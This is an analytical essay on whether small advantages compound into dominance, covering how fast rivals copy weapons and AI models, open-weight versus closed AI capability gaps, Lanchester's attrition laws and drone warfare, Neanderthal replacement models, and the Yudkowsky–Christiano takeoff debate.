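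Nuclear weapons are very expensive, but armed forces can acquire them without first reorganising, so Horowitz expects them to spread to states that want them and can afford them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing but requires a group to rethink how it fights. Young groups took it up, while the Provisional IRA, with its long-established methods, did not. Aircraft carriers require both a lot of money and major reorganisation. Britain built the first ones at the end of the First World War, but the American and Japanese navies did more to make them a main striking force, and very few navies have managed to do so since. On this account, a cognitive edge lasts longest when rivals must change how they work to use it.

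Germany took almost three years to bring a ship like Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* into service, even though the idea was no secret. An Italian designer had proposed such a ship in print in 1903, and the American and Japanese navies had plans of their own. The *Dreadnought*, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, carried ten heavy guns of one size and made every older battleship look obsolete. Germany's first ship of this type, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909. The new design had devalued Britain's many older battleships, so Germany could compete from a more even start. Britain stayed ahead by building more, and when war came in 1914 it had about 20 dreadnought battleships to Germany's 13 or so.

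The American government kept the atomic bomb as secret as it could. The United States tested one in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in August 1949, using plans from the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies' help. The Soviet programme also had to find uranium and build reactors, which stolen plans could do little to speed up. By the end of 1949 the Americans had about 200 bombs, so the Soviet Union had caught up in knowledge but not in numbers. The United States had not stopped its rival during its four years of monopoly.

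In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) argue that modern weapons are much harder to copy than battleships were. The F-35 runs on more than five million lines of software, compared with about a thousand for an American fighter of around 1960. A modern combat aircraft has some 300,000 parts, and a small fault in how they work together can ruin it. Much of the knowledge needed to build one exists only in the habits of experienced teams, so spies can't steal it in documents. Chinese hackers had stolen a great deal of American data, but China's J-20 stealth fighter still entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22, and without the engine its designers wanted.

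Part of that delay came from China's relative poverty rather than from complexity. Germany was Britain's industrial equal in 1906, but China was far poorer than the United States when work on the J-20 began. A richer China may copy faster, and in December 2024 observers photographed two new Chinese tailless combat aircraft in flight.

AI differs from ships and fighters in that a thief who steals a model's parameters, the numbers that training produces, has a perfect working copy. The thief still needs chips to run it and a skilled team to build the next model.

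### The lag in AI

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while developers of closed models keep the parameters to themselves. The most capable models have been closed ones, so researchers often measure how fast followers catch up by asking when a closed model first reached the score that a new open-weight model has just reached. The table uses measurements from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's collection of its own findings; from CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre; from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by its British counterpart; and from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

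| Published | Measured by | Comparison | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight against closed, general capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Same | 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | China's DeepSeek V4 Pro against American models, general capability | 8 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Open-weight against closed, cyber attack skills | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Same | 6 to 7 months |
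| December 2026 | Raschka | Best open-weight against closed, general capability | 93 days |

Epoch's general figures come from an index that combines many tests. On that index, the lead was about 7 points in the first measurement and 8 in the second. The margin of error for a single model spans about ten points, so the change from three months to four is too small to count as a trend.

Copying also looks cheaper than Mansfield found. In January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored within two points of it. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation as training GPT-5. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, and neither figure includes failed experiments or staff. Part of the saving came from general improvements in training methods, which the leader could use too.

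Estimates of the lag depend heavily on who sets the test. On DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI, which included some private tests, put the lag at about eight months. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On a private test of converting programs from one language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Private tests are usually the better guide, because developers can practise on public ones or train on the answers by accident.

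CAISI's results also show how large a gap in capability an eight-month lead can represent. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points higher than V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given task are roughly 13 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time.

Private tests don't always show a large gap, though. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a fully private test of office work on which Moonshot's next major model ranked second in the world in July 2026. It trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 31 points, a gap that means losing about 54 of every 100 comparisons on the usual scale for such ratings.

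The same model did much worse at hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on 20. A follower can therefore be almost level in one skill and far behind in another, which a single figure for "the AI gap" doesn't show.

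### From 3 points behind to 18

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. In the middle of 2026 the gap seemed to be closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and from 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 then beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one set of coding tests, and Axios ran an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3%, the lowest on record.

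Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its widely read index. Tests that were private or had hidden answers now made up 60% of the index, and scientific work and realistic programming got more weight. The gap between the leader and the best open-weight contender, Kimi K3.1 Pro, grew from 3 points to 12. Moonshot had not yet released that model's weights, and the best models people could download were 26 points behind. The older tests had probably hidden an existing difference, because a test can't separate models that can all do nearly everything on it.

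The gap then grew again, this time without a major change in the tests. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points more than its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher still. Qi (2026) points out in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are America's large models ahead again?") that by early December, Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. No Chinese model was left in the top ten. So the gap's growth from 3 to 12 points came mostly from better tests, and its growth from 12 to 18 came from new American models. Six weeks is too short to tell whether the second increase will last, since one Chinese release could undo much of it.

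Raschka's figure of 93 days and Qi's 18 points date from the same week, and both can be right. When researchers measure how long an open-weight model took to reach an earlier score, they count only gaps that have closed. If closed models jump ahead in November, the length of that new gap is unknown until an open-weight model catches up. A leader that improves quickly can also pull much further ahead in score while its lead in time stays the same.

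In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which one company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models took half as long to catch the first leader in each new era as in the one before. Three eras give only two halvings, and the result depends on which models and tests they picked. Even if the trend is real, the leader's advantage in capability stays the same if progress doubles in speed each time the lag halves.

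### Brakes on catching up

The published gaps also depend on conditions that may not last. One is distillation, in which a developer gives a stronger model many tasks, records its reasoning and answers, and trains a weaker model to reproduce them. Distillation is especially valuable for long tasks, such as finding a fault in a large program, because the weaker model learns more from a record of the failed attempts and corrections than from the finished code.

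In February 2026 Anthropic said it had traced more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 accounts, to teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax. Qi, who recounts this, notes that the figures are Anthropic's own and that outsiders can't tell how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress. American companies have since made distillation harder. If it contributed a lot, the lags of 2025 and early 2026 show how fast followers could move when distillation was easier, and they will now be slower to catch up.

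Distillation also works better for some skills than for others. The Decoder suggested distillation as a reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This may be because closed models refuse many requests to attack computers, so a distiller gets few examples to learn from.

Limits on chips act more slowly because companies can go on using chips they already have. A model released today partly reflects the chips its developer could get a year or two ago. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China and has been closing off Chinese companies' access to them in other countries. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. But chip limits also push companies to find substitutes. Gul reports that the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. The model quickly became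 one of the three most used on a large online marketplace.

A test score measures how good one copy of a model is, not how many copies its owner can run. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that country can do about ten times as much work. Differences in efficiency can widen or narrow that gap. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on the private office test and cost more to run than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scored lower. But a long simulated attack cost AISI an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with a Claude model.

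Finally, the leaders have models that outsiders can't test. Epoch warns that this probably makes the measured gap too small, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it privately, and releases it in April. If a follower finishes and immediately releases an equally good one in August, the public lag is four months but the real one is seven. If the follower instead finished its model in May and also held it back for three months, the real lag is four months, the same as the public one.

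## Does concentrating force multiply a small edge in battle?

A destroyed army cannot catch up by copying its opponent. In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester used equations to argue that modern weapons could let a slightly stronger army destroy a slightly weaker one, and included the argument in his book *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916). Osipov independently derived the same equations in *The Influence of the Numerical Strength of Engaged Forces in Their Casualties* (1915), published in a Russian military journal. An American naval officer, Jehu Chase, had worked on the problem in 1902, but his paper stayed classified until 1972.

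### Two laws of attrition

Suppose a red army of R soldiers and a green army of G soldiers can all see and shoot at each other. Each red soldier puts r enemies out of action per hour, and each green soldier g. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, writes the rates of loss as:

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Red's losses depend on how many greens are shooting, and not on how many reds there are to shoot at. Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides gives:

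rR² − gG² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, it stays positive, so green's numbers can fall to zero but red's can't. An army's strength is therefore its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, which is known as Lanchester's square law.

In Osipov's example, 1,000 riflemen fight 800 equally good ones, and each man hits 0.04 enemies per period. In the first period the larger side loses 32 men and the smaller side loses 40. After three periods the numbers are 909 and 683, so the ratio has risen from 1.25 to 1.33, and the larger side's advantage grows faster as the fight goes on. By the time the smaller side has nobody left, the larger side has 600 men, the square root of 1,000² − 800². In the equation for a lead, *a* is about 0.08 per period, twice the rate at which each man hits.

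Lanchester thought ancient battles had worked differently. A swordsman fights one opponent at a time, and the men behind him have to wait. If the two sides are equally good, they lose men at about the same rate, so an army of 1,000 that wipes out an army of 800 has about 200 men left. Artillery that fires blindly into an area has a similar effect, because a more crowded area means more hits. Each side's losses then depend on both armies' numbers, and rR − gG stays constant. Under this linear law, strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers, rather than by numbers squared.

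| Contest, fought until one side has nobody left | Winner's survivors, square law | Linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 against 800 | 600 | 200 |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 458 (42%) | 100 (9%) |
| 1,000 against 1,000, winners 10% more effective | 302 | 91 |
| 1,000 against two groups of 500, one after the other | 707 | None (a draw) |

Tactics partly determine which law applies. MacKay gives the example of tanks hidden at the edge of a wood. They can aim at an enemy in the open, while the enemy has to fire blindly at the trees.

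### Where skill counts

Under the square law, as *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out, soldiers must be four times as effective to hold off an army twice as large. Soldiers who are only three times as effective lose if they fight the whole army at once. But MacKay shows that if they can divide it into two halves and fight one half at a time, they win with 58% of their own force left.

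Splitting an enemy in two and fighting the halves in turn has the same effect as doubling the effectiveness of every one of your own soldiers. In the last row of the table, the 1,000 end with 707 survivors although they are no better than their opponents. They would also end with 707 if they fought all 1,000 enemies at once and were twice as good. A commander who knows where the enemy is, and can move before its two halves join up, therefore gets the same result as one with a far better army. The division has to be one-sided, because if both armies split in half and fight two identical battles, the outcome is the same as if neither had split.

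A single brilliant soldier adds very little to an army's strength. MacKay finds that the strength of a mixed army is its soldiers' average effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. One soldier in 1,000 who is ten times as effective as the rest raises the army's strength by 0.9%. If she can teach the other 999 to fight as she does, the army's strength rises tenfold, enough to hold off about 3,160 ordinary soldiers.

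Luck also matters more in small fights. If hits come at random, as in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat* (2019), the smaller side wins about a third of the time when 10 fight 11, about one time in nine when 100 fight 110, and about one time in 10,000 when 1,000 fight 1,100.

### Testing the laws on real battles

Osipov compiled figures for 38 large battles between 1805 and 1905, leaving out sieges and attacks on strong entrenchments. The larger side won 28 of them. It had fewer killed and wounded in 21 of the 38, more in 14 and the same number in three. He found that a curve with an exponent of 1.5 fitted the losses better than one with an exponent of 2, so numbers mattered more than the linear law predicts but less than the square law predicts.

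The best-known success for the square law is the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) used daily counts of American landings and casualties. About 73,000 Americans landed over the first week, against 21,500 Japanese. Engel's estimates imply that each Japanese soldier put an American out of action every 18 days on average, while the reverse took 94 days. The defenders were thus about five times as effective, largely because they fought from caves and bunkers. But the Americans had 3.4 times as many troops, and under the square law that ratio counts as 3.4 squared, or 11.5, which more than offset the defenders' greater effectiveness.

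Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, calculated that Engel's curve accounts for more than 99% of the variation in American troop numbers. A later correction of the landing figures, in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, made little difference. However, the best linear curve accounts for 90%, and Stymfal found many intermediate formulas that also pass 99%. Nobody has daily figures for the Japanese, so a formula only has to match their starting and final numbers.

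Iwo Jima was also a very unusual battle, since the defenders neither retreated nor received reinforcements. The laws fit much worse in battles where both armies could manoeuvre and historians have daily records for both. *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) fitted several versions to ten days of the German offensive in the Ardennes and found that the linear law did best. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used the whole campaign and concluded that neither law fitted. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explained the disagreement by showing that many formulas fit these battles about equally well, and none fits very well. *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) found that the square law with constant effectiveness failed in the Inchon–Seoul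 campaign of the Korean War.

The formulas in these tests differ mainly in the power to which they raise the number of troops. MacKay reports that Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles implies a power of only 0.7. Analysts later proposed a "logarithmic" law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size and the power is zero.

| Formula | Power of numbers | Effectiveness needed to match twice the numbers |
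|---|---|---|
| Square law | 2 | 4 times |
| Osipov's best fit | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| Linear law | 1 | 2 times |
| Hartley's fit | 0.7 | 1.6 times |
| Logarithmic law | 0 | Equal |

Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) found in *Putting the art before the force* that the logarithmic law fitted the tank battle of Kursk better than the other two, even though it sounds absurd, since soldiers become casualties mainly through what the enemy does. One suggested reason is planning. If a general sends 10,000 men to a quiet sector and 50,000 to one where he expects heavy fighting, the larger group will lose more men, but not because it is larger. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that planning explains the whole pattern. They also found that the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in the battle, which is a serious problem for Lanchester's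 equations because they treat every soldier as a shooter.

Taking account of the battle's phases makes the laws fit better, but this doesn't support them. When Thomas Lucas and J. A. Dinges divided Kursk into four phases, such as the attack on prepared defences and the withdrawal, all three laws accounted for about 80% of the variation in losses. The average losses in each phase accounted for about as much, so knowing whether an army was attacking or retreating was as useful as knowing its numbers and applying a law to them.

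Rubio-Campillo (2016), in *Model Selection in Historical Research Using Approximate Bayesian Computation*, ran simulations of more than 1,000 battles fought between 1620 and 1905. The square and linear laws matched the recorded casualties poorly. The best match was a version of the logarithmic law in which armies become less deadly as they tire. In that version, the side with lighter losses had on average 2.4 times its opponent's fighting value per soldier in the seventeenth century, but only 1.6 times after 1861. Rubio-Campillo suggests that armies became more alike as they standardised training, which made numbers more important relative to quality.

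These failures are evidence against using Lanchester's equations to forecast a campaign. They are weaker evidence against concentrating force, because an army's total size is a poor guide to which side has more troops at a particular crossroads. Bracken expected the square law to hold where both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law to hold where a campaign consists of many small fights in which the larger army usually has no local advantage.

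### Why most battles end early

Armies usually retreat long before they have lost everyone. Osipov estimated that a side gives up after losing about 20% of its men, though his translators note that analysts now reject any fixed figure. If 1,100 soldiers fight 1,000 under the square law and the smaller side retreats when it is down to 800, the larger side still has 922. Its 10% advantage has grown only to 15%. Two more battles without reinforcements, with the smaller side again retreating after losing 20% each time, would raise it to 34%. The dramatic results in the first table therefore require a loser who can't get away, or a winner who can keep attacking before the loser recovers.

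Terrain limits how many soldiers can fight at once. At Iwo Jima, some American troops spent the first four days capturing a mountain at the southern end of the island. According to Stymfal, this didn't weaken the main attack in the north, because the front there had no room for more soldiers. When an army has more soldiers than the ground can hold, the extra ones wait their turn like Lanchester's swordsmen, and the linear law applies instead of the square law.

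Concentrating everyone at the front would also leave nobody to bring up food, fuel and ammunition. MacKay considers a case in which each fighter's effectiveness is proportional to the number of support troops per fighter. An army of 1,000 that puts 900 at the front and 100 in support then has only 36% of the strength it would have with 500 in each role. Commanders also need reserves, since they rarely know where the enemy will attack. During the German breakthrough of 1940, Winston Churchill asked the French command where its strategic reserve was. He learned it had none, and took this as confirmation that the battle was lost.

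### How armies use what they have

Lanchester's equations take the constants r and g as given. In *Military Power*, the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that they depend above all on "force employment", the tactics and doctrine with which an army uses its troops and weapons. By 1914, firepower had become so deadly that soldiers who advanced in masses across open ground were likely to die. Armies learned to survive by using cover, spreading out, suppressing the enemy with supporting fire, and letting small units act on their own. They also kept reserves in depth and concentrated troops only at chosen points. Biddle calls this combination the modern system. An army that hasn't mastered it may lose its extra soldiers before they can do anything useful.

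According to a review in the Washington Examiner, he examined three battles that seem at first to favour explanations based on numbers or technology: the German breakthrough on the Somme in 1918, the failed British attempt to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood in 1944, and the Gulf War of 1991. He also used statistics and computer simulation.

Forecasts made before the Gulf War used computer models, historical comparisons and professional military judgement, but most overestimated American losses by more than a factor of ten. Even the closest estimate was more than twice the actual figure. The forecasters had clearly missed something important, but their errors alone don't show that it was tactics. A blog post, Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Biddle* (2006), notes that Biddle himself considers the result over-determined, since the coalition's technology would probably have won the war whatever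 tactics it used. He accepts that a large enough advantage in numbers or technology can outweigh better force employment.

If Biddle is right, thinking matters a great deal in war, but mostly in the form of what an organisation has learned. The modern system is publicly known, but it requires long training and junior officers who are free to make decisions, which some governments are afraid to allow. An army's advantage in using it can therefore last for decades, as the advantage in aircraft carriers did. Winning battles this way doesn't guarantee winning the war. Germany, for example, broke through on the Somme in March 1918 but had lost the war by November.

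### Drones and concentrated fire

In Ukraine, drones have made it dangerous to gather troops in one place. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War*, based on an October 2025 visit, reports that drones make it difficult or impossible to move vehicles within 15 kilometres of the front. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025) argues that cheap drones create a "mass effect" that challenges the traditional principle of concentrating force. Operators scattered over a wide area can all send drones at the same target, so an army can now concentrate its fire without gathering its troops. Machines can also partly make up for a shortage of soldiers. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes how outnumbered Ukrainian forces increasingly use them to hold the front line.

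Davis draws on Lanchester's laws and on the salvo equations, which Wayne Hughes developed for missile battles between warships. In Hughes's model, a side's losses in one exchange are:

(missiles on target − missiles intercepted) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose 11 ships meet 10, each ship can fire four missiles and intercept four, and one hit disables a ship. The larger fleet fires 44 missiles and the smaller one stops 40, so four ships are disabled. The smaller fleet fires 40, and the larger one stops them all. In the next exchange, the larger fleet fires 44 missiles at the six remaining ships, which can stop only 24. The other 20 are enough to disable all six. The larger fleet started with a 10% advantage and wins without losing a ship. But if every ship could intercept five missiles instead of four, neither fleet would lose any ships.

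Simulations of drone swarms contain similar thresholds. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), once the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a critical value, the attacking swarm fights as if it were 10 to 100 times as large. Such results depend heavily on the details of the simulation. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) gives three estimates of the number of defenders needed against 50 attackers: 21, 52 and 65, each from a different version of one model. The lowest comes from a version in which defenders that have been shot down still steer attackers away.

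Analysts disagree about how much drones have changed war as a whole. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that Ukraine's innovations together amount to a revolution in military affairs. A Hoover Institution analysis says drones have been less useful for taking and holding ground, and that armies still need armoured vehicles for that. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, expects the advantage to go to whichever side processes information and acts on it faster and at larger scale.

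Software removes one of the old limits on military skill, because a program that flies one drone well can fly all of them. The number of drones may still matter more than their quality. Under the square law, a program that makes every drone 10% more effective adds 10% to a fleet's strength, while a factory improvement that produces 10% more drones adds 21%.

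## Did a small mental difference let modern humans displace their relatives?

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for more than 300,000 years. Modern humans reached Europe about 44,000 years ago, and *Modeling the Disappearance of the Neanderthals* (Roberts and Bricher, 2018) reports that no reliably dated Neanderthal site is younger than 39,000 years. Between 1% and 4% of the DNA of people outside Africa seems to come from Neanderthals, so most experts think the two groups interbred.

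Modern humans' displacement of their relatives shows a small cognitive edge growing into complete dominance only if modern humans had an advantage, and if that advantage was in thinking rather than in numbers, clothing or resistance to disease. People often cite it as the clearest case.

### Small differences over thousands of years

In 1989 the archaeologist Ezra Zubrow modelled what happened when Neanderthals and modern humans met. He ran the model more than 300 times with different starting populations, growth rates and frequencies of contact. Roberts and Bricher report that the Neanderthals almost always died out between 2,500 and 7,500 years after contact. In a second model, from 2000, Zubrow found that direct contact and a death rate only about 2% higher than modern humans' could eliminate the Neanderthals in 1,000 to 7,500 years. Popular accounts often repeat the 1,000-year figure,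 which is his fastest result.

Flores, in *A mathematical model for Neanderthal extinction*, gives a formula for the effect of mortality alone. If both species have the same birth rate and compete for the same food and land, the ratio of Neanderthals (N) to modern humans (C) is:

N/C = A × e^(−β(1 − s)t)

Here A is the starting ratio, β is the Neanderthal death rate, and s is the modern human death rate as a fraction of β. Flores assumes an average lifetime of 30 to 40 years and an extinction that took 5,000 to 10,000 years, and concludes that the death rates differed by only 0.3% to 0.8%. But he counts the Neanderthals as extinct once the ratio has fallen by a factor of 2.7. Going from equal numbers to one Neanderthal for every hundred modern humans in the same time would require a difference of about 1.4% to 3.7%.

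A difference as small as 2%, compounded over 35-year lifetimes, would still leave Neanderthals 56% as numerous as modern humans after a thousand years, so contact probably caused much of the Neanderthals' decline in Zubrow's fastest runs. In his 1989 model, he assumed that contact always hurt Neanderthals. He concluded that they died out because there were few of them, not because they were poorly adapted.

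*Living on the edge* (Degioanni and colleagues, 2019) finds similar sensitivity in a model that tracks births and deaths by age. If survival among the youngest children fell by 0.4%, Neanderthals would die out in 10,000 years. If it fell by just under 1.5%, they would die out in less than 2,000. A 10% fall in infant survival, as a new disease might cause, would have killed them off much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

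The arithmetic is the same as for small differences in growth rates between firms. It shows that a tiny advantage is enough if it lasts for hundreds of generations, but we can't tell from it what the advantage was, because warmer clothes would produce the same curve as better reasoning.

### Culture and population size

In 2016 William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki proposed a model in which the advantage is cultural and feeds on itself. A larger population has more people who might invent something, so it can sustain more culture, such as better tools or a wider range of them. More culture lets the same land support more people. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018), in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*, explain that a population can therefore settle in either of two states, small with little culture or large with a lot. They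 write the growth of each species as:

dN₁/dt = rN₁ × (1 − (N₁ + bN₂)/M₁)

N₁ is the species' population, N₂ is its rival's, and r is the species' maximum growth rate. b is the pressure one rival exerts relative to one member of the species. M₁ is the number of people the land can support, and it jumps from a low value to a high one when the species has enough skilled members.

Suppose a region can support 1,000 people with simple culture or 3,000 with advanced culture, and a population needs 1,500 people to keep its advanced culture going. Suppose also that b is 0.5, so each person takes up half as much room for the other group as for their own. A band of 500 modern humans with advanced culture arrives among 1,000 Neanderthals with simple culture. For the newcomers, the region holds the equivalent of 1,000 people (500 plus half of 1,000) and has room for 3,000, so they multiply. For the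 Neanderthals, it holds the equivalent of 1,250 (1,000 plus half of 500) and has room for only 1,000, so their numbers fall even though they outnumber the newcomers two to one.

The newcomers have to pass 1,500 before their culture fades. Roberts and Bricher note that extinction is more likely in this model if populations grow faster than culture changes. The region then settles into one of these states:

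| Who has advanced culture | Modern humans | Neanderthals |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 667 | 667 |
| Only modern humans | 3,000 | 0 |
| Both | 2,000 | 2,000 |

In this model, the two species can have identical minds. History alone could have put modern humans in the large state and Neanderthals in the small one before they met. Stanford Bio-X, describing the 2016 research, notes that the two species' brains were essentially the same size.

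The bottom row of the table shows what would have happened if the Neanderthals had copied their rivals, but Wakano and colleagues leave copying between species out of their equations. Some archaeologists think Neanderthals did copy, citing the Châtelperronian, a set of tools and ornaments from France that most researchers attribute to late Neanderthals. Others think Neanderthals invented these things themselves, or that layers at one of the main sites got mixed. If Neanderthals copied well and still disappeared, culture can't be the whole explanation.

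### Replacement without any advantage

Chance and repeated migration might have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals. In *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, Kolodny and Feldman (2017) model Europe as a fixed number of territories, each with one band. Now and then a band dies out, and a copy of another band, chosen at random, takes its place. Neither species has an advantage, but bands of modern humans occasionally arrive from Africa.

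If there are 100 territories, the descendants of a newly settled band have a one-in-100 chance of eventually filling all of them. Most bands leave no descendants in the long run. But after 500 bands have settled, the chance that all of their lines have died out is less than 1%. Modern humans could return to Europe each time they died out there, but Neanderthals could not.

Kolodny and Feldman tested their model against an estimate that the species coexisted for 12,000 years. With 5,000 people in bands of 50, the model is consistent with that estimate if each territory changed hands at least about once every 500 years. If the overlap lasted only 5,000 years, as Roberts and Bricher's dates imply, territories would have to change hands at least once every 200 years or so, which is about 12% per generation. Small farming societies have had rates between 2% and 30%, so the shorter overlap makes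 the model less plausible but doesn't refute it.

In *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2018) object that if only one species could move into the other's land, it probably had an advantage. In their own model, 50 Neanderthal bands and 50 modern bands stand in a line, and the species compete only where they meet. The chance of each outcome follows the same formula as in Arthur's contest between two technologies. If modern humans win 51% of border contests, they have an 88% chance of taking the whole line, and if they win 52%, the chance is 98%.

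Chance alone is also slow in this model. If a band lasts about 20 years, pure chance needs at least 50,000 years to produce a replacement, but modern humans who won 55% of the contests would need only 10,000. Shultz and colleagues add that modern humans replaced the Denisovans of Asia and archaic populations in Africa as well as the Neanderthals. With equal numbers and no advantage, they would have won all three times with a probability of only one in eight. (If they had made up 70% of the combined population each time, it would have been about one in three.)

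Kolodny and Feldman's model already answers part of this objection. In it, modern humans usually displace their relatives even if bands migrate both ways, provided Africa had the larger population. It is unclear why Africa's population was larger. Smarter people could have fed more people, but Africa could also have had more habitable land during an ice age.

The Neanderthals might have died out even without competition. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, found that inbreeding, the difficulties animals have in very small groups, and random fluctuations could have been enough. This doesn't explain very well why a population that had survived several ice ages disappeared just after modern humans arrived. A 2025 model, *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, avoids that problem by assuming that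 small groups of modern humans repeatedly joined Neanderthal communities. With perhaps ten to a hundred times as many modern humans as Neanderthals, the Neanderthals would have been absorbed through interbreeding rather than defeated.

### Were Neanderthals less intelligent?

Villa and Roebroeks (2014), in *Neandertal Demise*, reviewed the archaeological evidence for eleven explanations of why Neanderthals disappeared, most of which assume that Neanderthals were inferior in some way. They found that none had adequate support. They compared Neanderthals only with modern humans who lived before 40,000 years ago, because later people benefited from later inventions. Neanderthals hunted large animals skilfully and also ate birds, rabbits, seafood and plants. They made pitch, used pigments, and probably wore eagle claws as ornaments.

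Chris Stringer of London's Natural History Museum once thought there was a major gap in behaviour between Neanderthals and modern humans. He now says the gap has narrowed but not closed, according to *Neanderthals as familiar strangers and the human spark*. Archaeologists may never settle this because, as Shultz and colleagues point out, a mental difference that changed death rates by 1% or 2% could easily leave no trace in stone tools.

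The case for a decisive cognitive edge rests mostly on the fact that modern humans outlasted their relatives. At least three other explanations fit that fact too, so I would not put much weight on this one.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The difference between humans and chimpanzees is much clearer. A human brain is about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and has broadly the same parts, but people have built cities and power stations, and chimpanzees now survive largely where people let them.

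In a written debate about how suddenly AI might become powerful, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about what this implies. Yudkowsky argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world. He reasons that natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in a few million years, so some fairly small change must turn a chimpanzee-like mind into one that can learn almost anything. Our ancestors' brains evolved for making stone tools and outwitting each other, but they turned out to be capable of designing a nuclear reactor too.

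Christiano thinks the jump looks sudden because evolution wasn't selecting for technology. A chimpanzee gains little from being slightly better at science, so natural selection could leave easy improvements in scientific ability untouched for millions of years. AI developers try to make every model more useful than the last, so they should find such improvements one at a time. A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* compares the jump to a physicist taking up abstract algebra late and learning it very fast. His progress in algebra looks like a leap, though his progress in physics was gradual.

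Yudkowsky replies that a small change with an enormous effect exists whether or not anyone was looking for it, and that AI developers may also stumble on something similar. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, adds that researchers overlook simple ideas too, as when most of them neglected neural networks after a critical book in 1969. These are fair points, but they show only that a sudden jump is possible, not that it is likely. Christiano puts the chance of one at about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

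### What culture added

The economist Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky about this in 2008, gives more of the credit to culture. People can pass on what they learn, so each generation starts with the discoveries of the ones before. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich collected the evidence for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). In one set of tests, two-and-a-half-year-old children did about as well as chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning from a demonstration. (Toddlers' brains are still growing, so this doesn't show that adults would do no better than chimpanzees without culture.)

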